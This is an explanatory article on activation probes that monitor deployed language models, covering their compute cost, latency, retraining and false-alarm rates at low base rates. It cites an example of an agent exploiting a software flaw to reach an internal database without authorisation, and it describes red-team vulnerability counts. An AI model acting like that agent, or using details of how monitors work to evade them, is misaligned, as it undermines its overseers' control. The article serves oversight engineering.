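# Monitoring a deployed language model's activations: cost, delay, false alarms and unanticipated patterns

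## What is an activation monitor, and which budgets must it meet?

An activation monitor is a safety system that scores a language model's internal computations while the model serves users. Companies that offer these models run monitors to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks or weapons. Now that models can work as agents, which operate software on their own, the companies also want to detect actions that nobody authorised. Most monitors work on text, but an activation monitor uses the numbers the model computes to produce its text. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the monitor costs very little to run, which explains most of the interest in the method. However, a monitor that scores every conversation has many chances to raise a false alarm.

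### From a token to a score

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector using the tokens that came before, so the vector for "bank" differs after a sentence about rivers and after one about loans. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. The model uses the activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process with the longer text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, or 188,416 numbers per token.

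None of those numbers carries a label. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one stated property, for instance that a request concerns an attack on a computer system. The simplest kind, the linear probe, needs one line of arithmetic and a cut-off:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{flag if } p > \tau$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_d$ are the numbers in the activation, $w_1$ to $w_d$ are weights that determine how much each number counts for or against the property, and $b$ is a constant. The formula for $p$, the sigmoid, maps the sum $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. The *threshold* $\tau$ is the score above which the monitor acts.

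Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (3, 1, −1), and the probe's weights were (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) with a constant of −0.5. The sum is 2.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 2.6, and the sigmoid turns 2.6 into about 0.93. The monitor flags the token if the threshold is 0.9 but not if it is 0.95. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse, without any change to the probe. A score of 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance that something is wrong, because scores reflect the training set, which usually has a far larger share of harmful examples than live traffic does.

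To train the monitor, developers run conversations they have labelled harmful or harmless through the language model, store the activations, and adjust the monitor's weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself does not change. Developers differ over which activations to use. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) use a single layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long vector, and in their tests, probes on fewer layers missed more attacks.

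A conversation of a thousand tokens produces a thousand activations, so the developer also needs a rule for combining them. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages over all tokens, which can hide one harmful passage in a long document. Taking the highest score instead will catch that passage, but it will also respond to any isolated high score.

### Probes and text classifiers

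The main alternative to an activation monitor is a *text classifier*, a separate language model that reads the conversation as text and returns a verdict. Developers either fine-tune it on labelled examples or prompt it with a plain-language description of what to look for. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares prompting with probing, which it treats as the two common approaches.

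Text classifiers are expensive because they process the whole conversation a second time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost by multiplying the monitor's input and output tokens by their respective prices and adding the results. If the developer averages several verdicts, the output cost grows in proportion. Prices differ by roughly a factor of ten between small and large models, so a developer can save money by choosing a weaker classifier. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a classifier about as capable as the model it guards on all traffic could double the cost of serving. A probe avoids the second pass because it uses activations that the model already computes, and adds only a weighted sum.

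Probes are, however, less flexible than text classifiers. When the rules change, a developer can rewrite a text classifier's instructions in an afternoon, but a probe needs new labelled examples and new training. Kramár and colleagues also consider language models inherently more robust than probes when traffic looks different from the training data. A text classifier can also output a written reason for its decision, while a probe outputs only a number. *GateWatch* (2026), which proposes readable rules in place of ordinary probes, points out that a probe's decisions are hard to explain or debug because its weights are spread over thousands of unlabelled activation values. This matters more with more probes, and a developer may need many for one model because each detects only one property.

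A method that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 falls between the two. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system appends a short instruction after each reply, asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation. The verdict is text and includes a category of harm and a one-sentence explanation. Producing it takes little extra compute because the model's intermediate results for the conversation are still stored (in the "KV cache"), so the model has to process only the instruction and a few tokens of answer. The developer can therefore get a text verdict without a second reading of the conversation, provided it is willing to let the model assess itself.

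### Four measures of error

Four terms recur wherever developers compare monitors:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags.
- *Recall* is the share of target cases that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real.
- The *base rate* is how often the target occurs in all traffic.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of those that mattered most. These recall figures are measured against the stronger classifier, so they leave out harmful conversations that it missed. Recall and the false positive rate alone don't determine precision, which also depends on the base rate. At the same threshold, the same monitor has lower precision where its target is rarer.

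### The four budgets

A monitor on live traffic has to stay within four budgets. The first is *computation*, the extra processing, which the developer usually states as a percentage of the cost of serving the model. The second is *delay*, either a longer wait before the reply begins or slower text after that. The third is the number of *wrongly blocked users*, people who are refused a legitimate request. The fourth is *reviewers' time*, the hours that trained staff can give to cases that software cannot settle.

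Exceeding any one of these budgets can make a system impractical. Anthropic's first generation of text classifiers for detecting weapons-related requests added 23% to computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic, about one request in 260. Cunningham and colleagues write that the added computation and the refusals limited how far the company could deploy the classifiers.

An overall refusal rate can also hide differences between groups of users. Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with text classifiers, each set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did. Security engineers and chemists may therefore be refused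 much more often than average.

The consequences of a flag depend on what the developer does with it. *Blocking* stops the reply. It takes no staff time and little computation, but every false alarm affects a user, and the check must finish before the text is sent to prevent harm altogether, which can delay the reply. *Escalating* sends the case to a monitor that uses more computation. This delays the reply only if it waits for the outcome, and a false alarm at this stage doesn't cause a refusal. Because Cunningham and colleagues' low-computation monitor only escalates, they can let it flag a much larger share of traffic than they could refuse.

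*Logging* stores a record and lets the conversation continue. Self-assessment works this way, and BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that Anthropic leaves blocking to separate safeguards that act in real time. When a conversation is flagged, logging uses almost none of the four budgets, but it also prevents nothing at that moment. The record is useful only if a person or another program examines it later. Customers may also not want the developer to keep their conversations, which is a constraint outside the four budgets. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), address this by leaving the records in storage that the customer controls and pays for.

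*Alerting a person* uses reviewers' time, which is the hardest budget to enlarge. More processors can handle more escalations, but each alert needs a trained person's attention, and false alarms delay the review of real cases. Anthropic's self-assessment attaches a priority score to each flagged conversation so that reviewers can start with the most serious. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards instead send the customer's own security team a file that contains neither prompts nor responses, and that team reviews the case.

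### Which text, and whose conduct

Monitors differ in how much of a conversation they cover. An *input* monitor scores the user's request before the model answers. It can stop a harmful reply before the model writes it, but it has no information about what the model would have said. Kramár and colleagues study only input monitors and leave probes on the model's outputs to future work. An *output* monitor scores only the reply, without the request that may be needed to understand it.

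An *exchange* monitor scores the reply together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with scoring the two separately by asking red-teamers, people who look for a system's weaknesses on its developer's behalf, to get past text classifiers of each kind. The red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against a single exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. The size of the gain is uncertain because only two vulnerabilities were found in the exchange system and the two systems guarded different models. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute because a larger model had to process the replies.

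Users see a reply as it is generated, so a monitor that waits until the end is too late to withhold anything. *Streaming* monitors therefore update their score as the model produces tokens. A false alarm at any token cuts off the rest of the reply, and a long reply has thousands of tokens at which one could occur. To reduce this risk, Cunningham and colleagues smooth the sums $z$ with a running average that gives the most weight to recent tokens. The system updates the average after each token and needs to store only one number to do so.

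Suppose the toy probe's running average starts at zero and each new value counts for half. If one token has a sum of 2.6 between two tokens at −3, the average peaks at 0.55, which the sigmoid turns into 0.63, below a threshold of 0.9. If every token has a sum of 2.6, the average goes from 1.3 to 1.95 to 2.28, and the score passes 0.9 on the third token. Averaging prevents one odd token from stopping a reply, but the flag comes two tokens later.

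Monitors also differ in whose conduct they are meant to catch. *Misuse* is harm that the user intends, as when a person asks the model for help with an attack. *Misbehaviour* is harm that comes from the model itself when an agent goes beyond what its user asked for. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database without authorisation. A monitor on the input can often detect misuse, because the request reveals the user's purpose. But a monitor that covers only the input will miss misbehaviour when the request is ordinary and the evidence lies in what the agent does many steps later.

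The consequences of a false alarm also differ. If the monitor wrongly flags misuse, the developer refuses a customer, whereas a false alarm about an agent working inside the developer's own company interrupts a task and takes up an engineer's time, which the developer may be readier to accept. In both cases, checking one exchange at a time can miss harm that builds up over several requests that look innocent individually. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards therefore look for patterns across requests.

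### Who runs probes on live traffic

By late 2026, public reports described three large developers using or testing activation monitors. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) names activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring for misbehaviour by its own agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward) of frontier models and internal traffic from the coding agent Codex skip this layer because of the probes' sensitivity and go straight to a more expensive monitor. Cunningham and colleagues document Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, a trial in which a system scored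 real traffic alongside the existing safeguards.

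## What does a probe add to the cost and delay of serving a model?

A linear probe adds almost no arithmetic, but it can slow a language model down considerably because extracting the activations can interrupt software that engineers have tuned to produce text as fast as possible. In published measurements, the effect ranges from a slowdown of under 0.5% to replies that start about ten times later. Most of the difference comes from how the developer connects the probe to the model.

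### Counting the operations

A linear probe's weighted sum takes two operations for each number in the activation, one multiplication and one addition, so a probe on $L$ layers with $d$ numbers each needs about $2Ld$ operations per token. A separate language model uses each of its $N$ parameters (the weights it learned in training) about once per token, also in one multiplication and one addition:

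$$C_{\text{probe}} \approx 2Ld, \qquad C_{\text{model}} \approx 2N$$

Some models switch on only part of their parameters for each token, in which case $N$ counts only that part.

Cunningham and colleagues apply these formulas to a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. The probe reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token. A text classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. The classifier's estimate is low because it leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the conversation.

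This example may use too few layers and too small a width for Gemma 3 27B. With 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per layer, the probe would need about 667,000 operations, and the classifier would still need 12,000 times as many.

Gemma 3 27B, the model being monitored, needs about 54 billion operations per token. The classifier would add 15% to that, and the larger version of the probe about 0.001%. If arithmetic were the only source of delay, the slowdown from a linear probe would be too small to measure.

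More elaborate probes need more arithmetic. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, compared three designs on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. The simplest pools the activations with a fixed rule, such as averaging, and has about 3,000 trainable parameters. The second learns how much weight to give each token and each layer, and has about 100,000. The largest uses attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different tokens, and has up to 35 million.

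The larger probes were more accurate. Meyoyan and Del Corro trained all three on one safety dataset and tested them on another, ToxicChat, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. From smallest to largest, the probes scored 53, 65 and 73. WildGuard, a separate text classifier with 7 billion parameters, scored 71. Only the largest probe, which has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest, matched WildGuard in this test.

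Even the largest probe takes up far less memory than a 7-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the probe's 35 million parameters occupy 70 megabytes, while the model occupies 14 gigabytes. Those 14 gigabytes are more than a sixth of the memory on an 80-gigabyte accelerator, the processor (usually a GPU) that runs large models. The developer could otherwise use that memory to serve more conversations at once.

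### Why reading an activation can slow the model

Companies run their models inside a *serving engine*, a program that produces text for many users at once. The engine gets much of its speed by keeping the accelerator busy without help from the computer's ordinary processor. It records the sequence of operations that produces a token and replays the recording (a "CUDA graph"), so the ordinary processor doesn't have to issue each operation again. It also saves memory by overwriting an activation as soon as the model no longer needs it.

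The easiest way to read an activation is with a *hook*, but this conflicts with this design. A hook is a function that developers attach to a chosen part of a model in PyTorch, the software library in which they write most models, and it runs whenever that part finishes. An ordinary hook runs on the computer's main processor, so the engine can't replay its recording. If the hook also copies the activation to the computer's main memory, the accelerator may have to wait for the copy to finish.

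Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured how much each problem contributes. They ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 64 requests at once and exported its activations in several ways:

- Hugging Face's built-in export leaves the model's computation almost unchanged but makes the accelerator wait for the copy. It added 106% to the time for processing the prompts and 11% to the time for producing a token.
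- A version of the researchers' own tool that relied on callbacks to the main processor added 22% and 64%. Almost all of this came from slower computation.
- Ordinary PyTorch hooks have both problems and added 114% and 117%.

Waiting for the copy slows the model more while it processes the prompt than while it generates a reply, because it processes all the prompt's tokens together. In this test, that meant copying activations for 8,192 tokens at once. During generation, the model produces only one new token per request at each step.

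Copying activations takes so long because there is so much data. Gemma-2-9B, an older Google model, has 42 layers with 3,584 numbers each, or about 150,000 numbers per token. At two bytes each, they take up 300 kilobytes. The activations for an 8,000-token prompt therefore fill 2.4 gigabytes, compared with a few dozen kilobytes for the prompt's text. If the developer computes a linear probe's score on the accelerator, the engine has to send out only one number per token.

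### Exporting whole vectors

Some uses require the full activations, such as storing traffic so that researchers can test new probes on it later. Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib for this purpose. It quickly copies each activation into a reserved area of the accelerator's memory and reuses that area in rotation. A separate process then moves the data to main memory while the model continues with the next token. The engine's recording includes the copying step, so replay still works.

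To test DMI-Lib under realistic conditions, the researchers sent requests at random intervals to three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, at average rates from 1 to 256 requests per second. Every system tested had to export the activations of all layers. The researchers measured the *time to first token*, the delay between a request and the start of the reply, and the *time per output token*, the delay between successive tokens of the reply.

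With DMI-Lib, the time to first token stayed close to that of the engine without export. The time per output token rose by less than 10% at up to 16 requests per second. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

The alternatives were much slower. With vLLM-Hook, an IBM plug-in for the open-source engine vLLM, the median time to first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds at only one request per second, compared with 12 to 34 without it. Each later token took five to eight times as long. NVIDIA's engine, TensorRT-LLM, has a debugging feature that can export activations. With this feature on, Qwen3-4B took 9.3 milliseconds per token, compared with 4.5 on plain vLLM. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two engines, because the baseline was not TensorRT-LLM with the feature off.

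The result for vLLM-Hook applies to an early version. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a redesigned plug-in that keeps the engine's recordings intact by default. The paper describes the remaining slowdown as small but gives no figures, so it is unclear how the new version compares with DMI-Lib.

Even with background copying, the reserved area fills up if the model produces activations faster than the connection to main memory can carry them. A larger area only postpones this. Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded the connection by exporting data from 325 points in a model while it processed prompts, and processing took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. When they exported data from only a small selection of points, it took 13% to 32% longer than normal.

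Under such an overload, the engine must either wait or discard data. When DMI-Lib skipped some of the requests, the added time fell from 692% to 56%. A researcher collecting examples can often accept these gaps, but in safety monitoring they leave requests unchecked when traffic is heaviest.

The reserved area also leaves less memory for conversations. On an 80-gigabyte accelerator running Qwen3-14B, reserving 2 gigabytes reduced the maximum number of simultaneous requests from 124 to 116.

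### Computing the score in place

A developer who needs only a verdict can avoid most of these costs. The sum that a linear probe computes over several layers splits into one part per layer:

$$z = b + w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2 + \dots + w_L \cdot x_L$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the whole activation at layer $\ell$, $w_\ell$ is the list of weights for that layer, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. When the model finishes a layer, the engine can compute that layer's part, add it to the total and overwrite the activation as usual, so it never has to keep the activations of all layers at once.

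The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes an open-source probe that runs inside the serving engine. The probe uses activations from three layers and scores the user's intent, the safety of the reply and the risk that the reply contains invented facts. The laboratory measured the delay on its model Ling-3.0-flash with prompts of 8,192 tokens, replies of 1,024 tokens and 1 to 32 simultaneous requests.

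When the probe scored only the reply, the time per output token rose by 0.18% to 0.45%. The time to first token didn't change measurably, as expected, because the probe did nothing until the reply began. When the probe also scored the prompt, the average time to first token rose by 0.9% to 2.3%. The 2.3% figure is unreliable because the results varied between rounds by more than the increase itself. The long prompts may make the percentages look smaller, since the model itself does more work per request.

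A developer may want to run many probes on one model. In *GateWatch*, Firas Spanioli and Yaniv David measured the computing overhead of running 1,000 probes at once on Gemma-2-9B, using vLLM and a single 80-gigabyte accelerator. Most of the probes had random weights or were artificial variations of real ones, so the test did not measure their accuracy or how many false alarms they would raise together.

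On a single layer, 1,000 linear probes were cheap in every arrangement, and the engine kept about 98% of its throughput, the amount of text it produces per second. The arrangement mattered much more when the probes used all 42 layers and averaged over all tokens of the prompt:

| 1,000 probes on all layers and tokens | Memory for weights | Data kept per request | Memory left for conversations | Throughput | Increase in slowest token delays |
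|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, activations kept until the end | 287 MiB | 588 KiB | 76.5% | 85.1% | not measured |
| Linear, scored in place | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB | 99.3% | 95.8% | 8.4% |
| Small neural networks | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB | 68.5% | 81.3% | 23.7% |
| GateWatch's readable rules | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB | 99.8% | 97.1% | 5.5% |

The percentages for memory and throughput are relative to the same engine without probes. The last column gives the change, at eight requests per second, in the 99th-percentile token delay, which only 1% of token delays exceed. Without probes, the engine could handle 11.2 requests per second. This fell to 97.4% of that rate with linear probes scored in place and to 81% with small neural networks.

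GateWatch's rules need so little memory because each one checks only whether a handful of features are active. These features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. GateWatch computes only the features its rules need, and rules that need the same feature share the result. Probes that needed more of these features slowed serving the most in the test, reducing throughput to 66% and nearly doubling the slowest token delays.

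When the linear probes used all layers but only the last token, scoring in place gave higher throughput than keeping the activations (95% against 92%), but the slowest token delays grew by 10.3% instead of 4.5%. A developer who has promised customers a maximum delay may care more about the longer delays than about throughput.

Based on the operation count, a linear probe should add about 0.001% to the work of serving the model. The measured increase in delay or loss of throughput is hundreds of times larger, between a few tenths of a percent and 5% for most in-place systems. This is still much less than the 23% that Anthropic's first text classifiers added to computation, and the highest losses occurred with 1,000 probes rather than one.

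### The running average in a single number

The difference between 588 and 3.9 KiB in the table comes from a property of linear probes. The average of a linear probe's scores over many tokens equals its score on the average activation:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w \cdot x_t + b\right) = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\right) + b$$

The engine can therefore average scores instead of activations. Averaging activations across all layers of Gemma-2-9B means storing 150,528 numbers for each request, or 588 KiB at four bytes each (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). Averaging scores means storing one number per probe, or 3.9 KiB for 1,000 probes. This doesn't work for a small neural network, because averaging its scores generally gives a different result from scoring the average activations. If its designers trained it on average activations, the engine has to store those.

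For streaming, Cunningham and colleagues train the probe with an average over only the last 16 tokens. In live use, the system would have to store 16 numbers to do the same, so they replace this window with an exponential moving average:

$$m_t = (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1} + \alpha z_t$$

The new average $m_t$ combines the previous average $m_{t-1}$ with the sum $z_t$ for the latest token, which receives a share $\alpha$ of the weight. The system needs to keep only $m_{t-1}$, because it already includes the effect of all earlier tokens. Each token's influence is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ at every step, so old tokens fade instead of dropping out after 16 steps.

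A smaller $\alpha$ gives a steadier score but a later alarm. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the toy probe in the previous section passed its threshold on the third token. With $\alpha = 0.12$, at which the averaged tokens are typically about as old as those in a 16-token window, it would pass on the 15th. Yu and colleagues measured 7 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B, so 15 tokens take about a tenth of a second. The added computation is the same either way, but by the later alarm the user could already have seen 15 tokens of a harmful reply.

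### Before, during or after the reply

How long a monitor makes the user wait depends on when it checks the conversation. A model has to process the entire prompt before it can produce the first token, so the prompt's activations are ready by then and a probe can score them with very little extra delay. SingProbe measured this delay at 1% to 2% of the time to first token.

A text classifier has to process the prompt separately from the guarded model. If it starts only after the guarded model has finished with the prompt, the user waits for the whole check. If both run at the same time on separate hardware, a small classifier may finish first and cause no delay, although the developer still pays for the computation. A monitor's processing cost is therefore separate from the delay it causes, and a developer may be able to reduce the delay by paying for more hardware.

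A system that checks a reply while the model is generating it must either hold back text that the monitor has not yet approved or show that text to the user. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier first checks the prompt and then processes the reply in batches of tokens. If a batch has 50 tokens and the model needs 7 milliseconds for each, holding text back delays it by up to 350 milliseconds, plus the time for the check. A probe can score each token as the model produces it, so its delay comes mainly from the running average.

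If the system withholds the text until it has checked the complete reply, the user has to wait for the whole reply to be generated. For 1,024 tokens at 7 milliseconds each, this takes more than seven seconds, compared with a normal time to first token of a few hundredths of a second for the models that Yu and colleagues tested. If the system sends the text immediately, checks it later and only logs the result, the check doesn't delay the reply.

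When many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, a serving engine can save time by storing its intermediate results for that text and reusing them. The model then doesn't recompute the activations for that text, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt would need stored scores for it. Spanioli and David turned off this reuse when they measured throughput, so their results don't include the extra work of storing and looking up those scores.

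### Labels, retraining and recalibration

A probe also requires work that serving measurements don't include, because it needs labelled examples, and good ones take considerable effort to produce. For SingProbe, Ant Group's laboratory combined publicly available safety datasets that followed different rules, so it had to convert their labels to common categories. It then used language models to check the labels. Where labels were missing or doubtful, several large models labelled each example repeatedly, and the laboratory discarded examples where the models' labels didn't agree on whether the content was safe.

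The laboratory also generated examples to cover rare kinds of harm. For each category, one model wrote harmful requests and another wrote harmless requests on the same topics in similar words. Without such pairs, a probe might learn to detect a topic such as chemistry instead of harmful intent. A third model checked the examples, and the laboratory removed any where that model's label differed from the intended one.

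The number of labelled examples a probe needs depends on how reliable it has to be. Spanioli and David used about 1,000 for most of their tasks, but their rules averaged only 80% accuracy, which would mean far too many errors on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that using more than a quarter of their training data did not improve the probe. They took the labels for this experiment from a text classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, and these worked about as well as labels from their usual process. A developer that already has a good text classifier can therefore use it to label a probe's training data.

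When the developer releases a new model, it has to train a new probe, though it can reuse the labels. A probe's weights apply to particular positions in one model's activations, and those positions may represent something else after new training. Cunningham and colleagues developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4, and the production version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses that model's activations. SingProbe has separate versions for 29 models. GateWatch's rules also require a sparse autoencoder for the monitored model. A text classifier can keep working with a new model because its input is still text, though the developer should check that it works well on the new model's replies.

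To adapt a probe to a new model, the developer retrains it on that model's activations. Fitting the weights takes so little compute that Meyoyan and Del Corro could try about 100 configurations per dataset. They could store the activations first, so that the large model processed each example only once. Long conversations would require a lot of storage, since a single 8,000-token prompt takes 2.4 gigabytes.

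The developer then has to choose a new threshold, because the same score may correspond to a different false positive rate on the new model. If the target rate is low, this requires many harmless examples. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test on 10,000 harmless exchanges will produce ten false alarms on average, but could easily produce seven or thirteen by chance. The developer needs a much larger sample to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.13%.

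Even changing the serving software can affect a probe. Spanioli and David compared their rules' decisions inside vLLM with those from a different program running the same model. The decisions differed in 14 of 7,014 cases, or 0.2%, which is consistent with small differences in how the two programs round numbers. This difference hardly matters on a benchmark with 80% accuracy, but it is twice the 0.1% refusal rate at which Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers for testing. A developer with a similarly strict target should therefore check the threshold again after changing the software, even if the model is the same.

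## How many false alarms can a monitor afford when its target is rare?

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 2,000 will raise about fifty false alarms for every real case it catches. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of its flags to be correct. Whether the developer needs a rate that low depends on what happens after a flag, because a second check by software is far less disruptive than refusing a customer or waking an engineer.

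### From error rates to precision

Let $b$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall and $a$ the false positive rate. Among $N$ exchanges, $bN$ are harmful, and the monitor flags $rbN$ of them. The other $(1-b)N$ are harmless, and the monitor wrongly flags $a(1-b)N$ of those. Dividing the real flags by all flags gives the precision, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + a(1-b)}$$

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. These numbers are invented. Of the 1,000 harmful exchanges each day, the monitor flags 950 and misses 50. It also flags 0.05% of the 99,999,000 harmless exchanges, or about 50,000. About 950 of the 50,950 flagged exchanges are therefore harmful, a precision of about 1.9%.

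Better recall would barely improve precision. Catching all 1,000 harmful exchanges would raise it only to 2.0%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 16%. Half of the flags are correct when true flags equal false ones, or $rb = a(1-b)$, which here requires a false positive rate of about one in 105,000.

The base rate matters just as much. With the same monitor and the same amount of traffic, precision ranges from almost perfect to almost zero:

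| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Real flags per day | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.5 million | 25,000 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 50,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9 or 10 | 50,000 | 0.02% |

Test sets often resemble the top row, because developers need enough harmful examples to measure recall. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that both can mislead if the test set contains too many of those events. It also advises researchers to relate false positives to the amount of harmless traffic, so readers can judge the resulting workload.

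Computer security has the same problem. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that a network intrusion detector needs a very low false positive rate to be useful, since nearly all network activity is innocent. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reviews detectors that work without a list of known attacks, for example by looking for unusual activity. Most of those using machine learning still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, and the rare exceptions reached one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, the monitor in the illustration would raise 100,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

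### What each action can bear

A precision of 1.9% means 53 false alarms for each correct flag. If the developer takes the same action on every flag, the action is worthwhile only when its benefit in one real case outweighs the harm of 53 mistakes. A developer might accept wrongly refusing 53 users to stop one person from getting help with a biological weapon, but not to stop one insult. Kramár and colleagues make a similar judgement when they weight errors differently in comparing probes.

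Developers can make false alarms less harmful by choosing a milder action than refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it had its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests. Anthropic considers this a far better experience than an outright refusal, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The company deliberately made these safeguards cautious and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for its coding tool Codex, in which work that looks like a cyberattack may go to the older model GPT-5.2.

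False alarms do more harm when they can lead to a loss of access. For some models, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access after suspicious cybersecurity activity. If a customer labels each of its users with an identifier, only the user concerned may lose access, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, so one mistaken judgement could interrupt the work of thousands of people.

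Escalating to another monitor is among the cheapest responses to an alarm. In the illustration, a false positive rate of 0.05% would mean about 50,000 extra checks a day, and a rate of 5% would mean 5 million. A developer can handle even 5 million by buying computation.

People can't review this many flags. At ten minutes per flag, 50,950 flags would take about 8,500 hours, or more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts every day. The 950 correct flags alone would fill about 20 shifts, so even a monitor with no false alarms would need a sizeable team of reviewers.

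If an alert wakes an engineer, false alarms must be rarer still. To cause only one a day, the monitor would need a false positive rate of one in 100 million. Such a low rate is hard to confirm. If a monitor raises no false alarm on $n$ independent harmless exchanges, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Confirming a rate of one in 100 million would therefore require 300 million exchanges, or three days of the service's entire traffic, and someone would have to know that every exchange was harmless.

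### Many probes on one exchange

Spanioli and David ran 1,000 probes at once with little loss of speed, but false alarms would limit such a system much sooner than computation. Suppose each of $k$ probes looks for a different kind of harm, and the system flags an exchange whenever at least one probe does. One probe correctly passes a harmless exchange with probability $1-a$. If the probes make their mistakes independently, all of them pass it with probability $(1-a)^k$. The share of harmless traffic that the system flags is therefore

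$$1-(1-a)^k$$

With a false positive rate of 0.05% per probe, 10 probes flag 0.5% of harmless traffic, 100 probes flag 4.9%, and 1,000 probes flag 39%. In the illustration, 1,000 probes would flag about 39 million harmless exchanges a day. Keeping the combined rate at 0.05% would require a false positive rate of about one in two million for each of the 1,000 probes. A developer setting such a threshold would need 20 million harmless exchanges to expect ten false alarms from one probe.

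The formula assumes that the probes' false alarms are independent, which is unlikely for real probes on the same model. A harmless question about the history of nerve gas might trigger a probe for chemical weapons and another for poisons. When false alarms overlap, the system flags fewer exchanges. Together, the 1,000 probes would flag 0.05% of harmless traffic if they all made the same mistakes, and 50% if their mistakes never overlapped. If they fell into 20 groups of 50, with identical mistakes within each group and independent mistakes between groups, they would flag about 1%.

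Overlap between probes doesn't reduce the number of individual alarms. On average, 1,000 probes, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, raise one alarm for every two harmless exchanges, or 50 million a day. With complete overlap, 50,000 exchanges each set off all 1,000 probes. This is easier for reviewers, who can deal with all the alarms on an exchange together, but it concentrates the false alarms on the same kinds of harmless request.

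Correlation has the opposite effect when the system acts only if two monitors agree. In the illustration, two independent monitors with the same error rates would both raise only 25 of the same false alarms a day. They would both flag about 90% of harmful exchanges, so precision would rise from 1.9% to 97%. If the monitors always made the same mistakes, requiring them to agree would leave precision at 1.9%.

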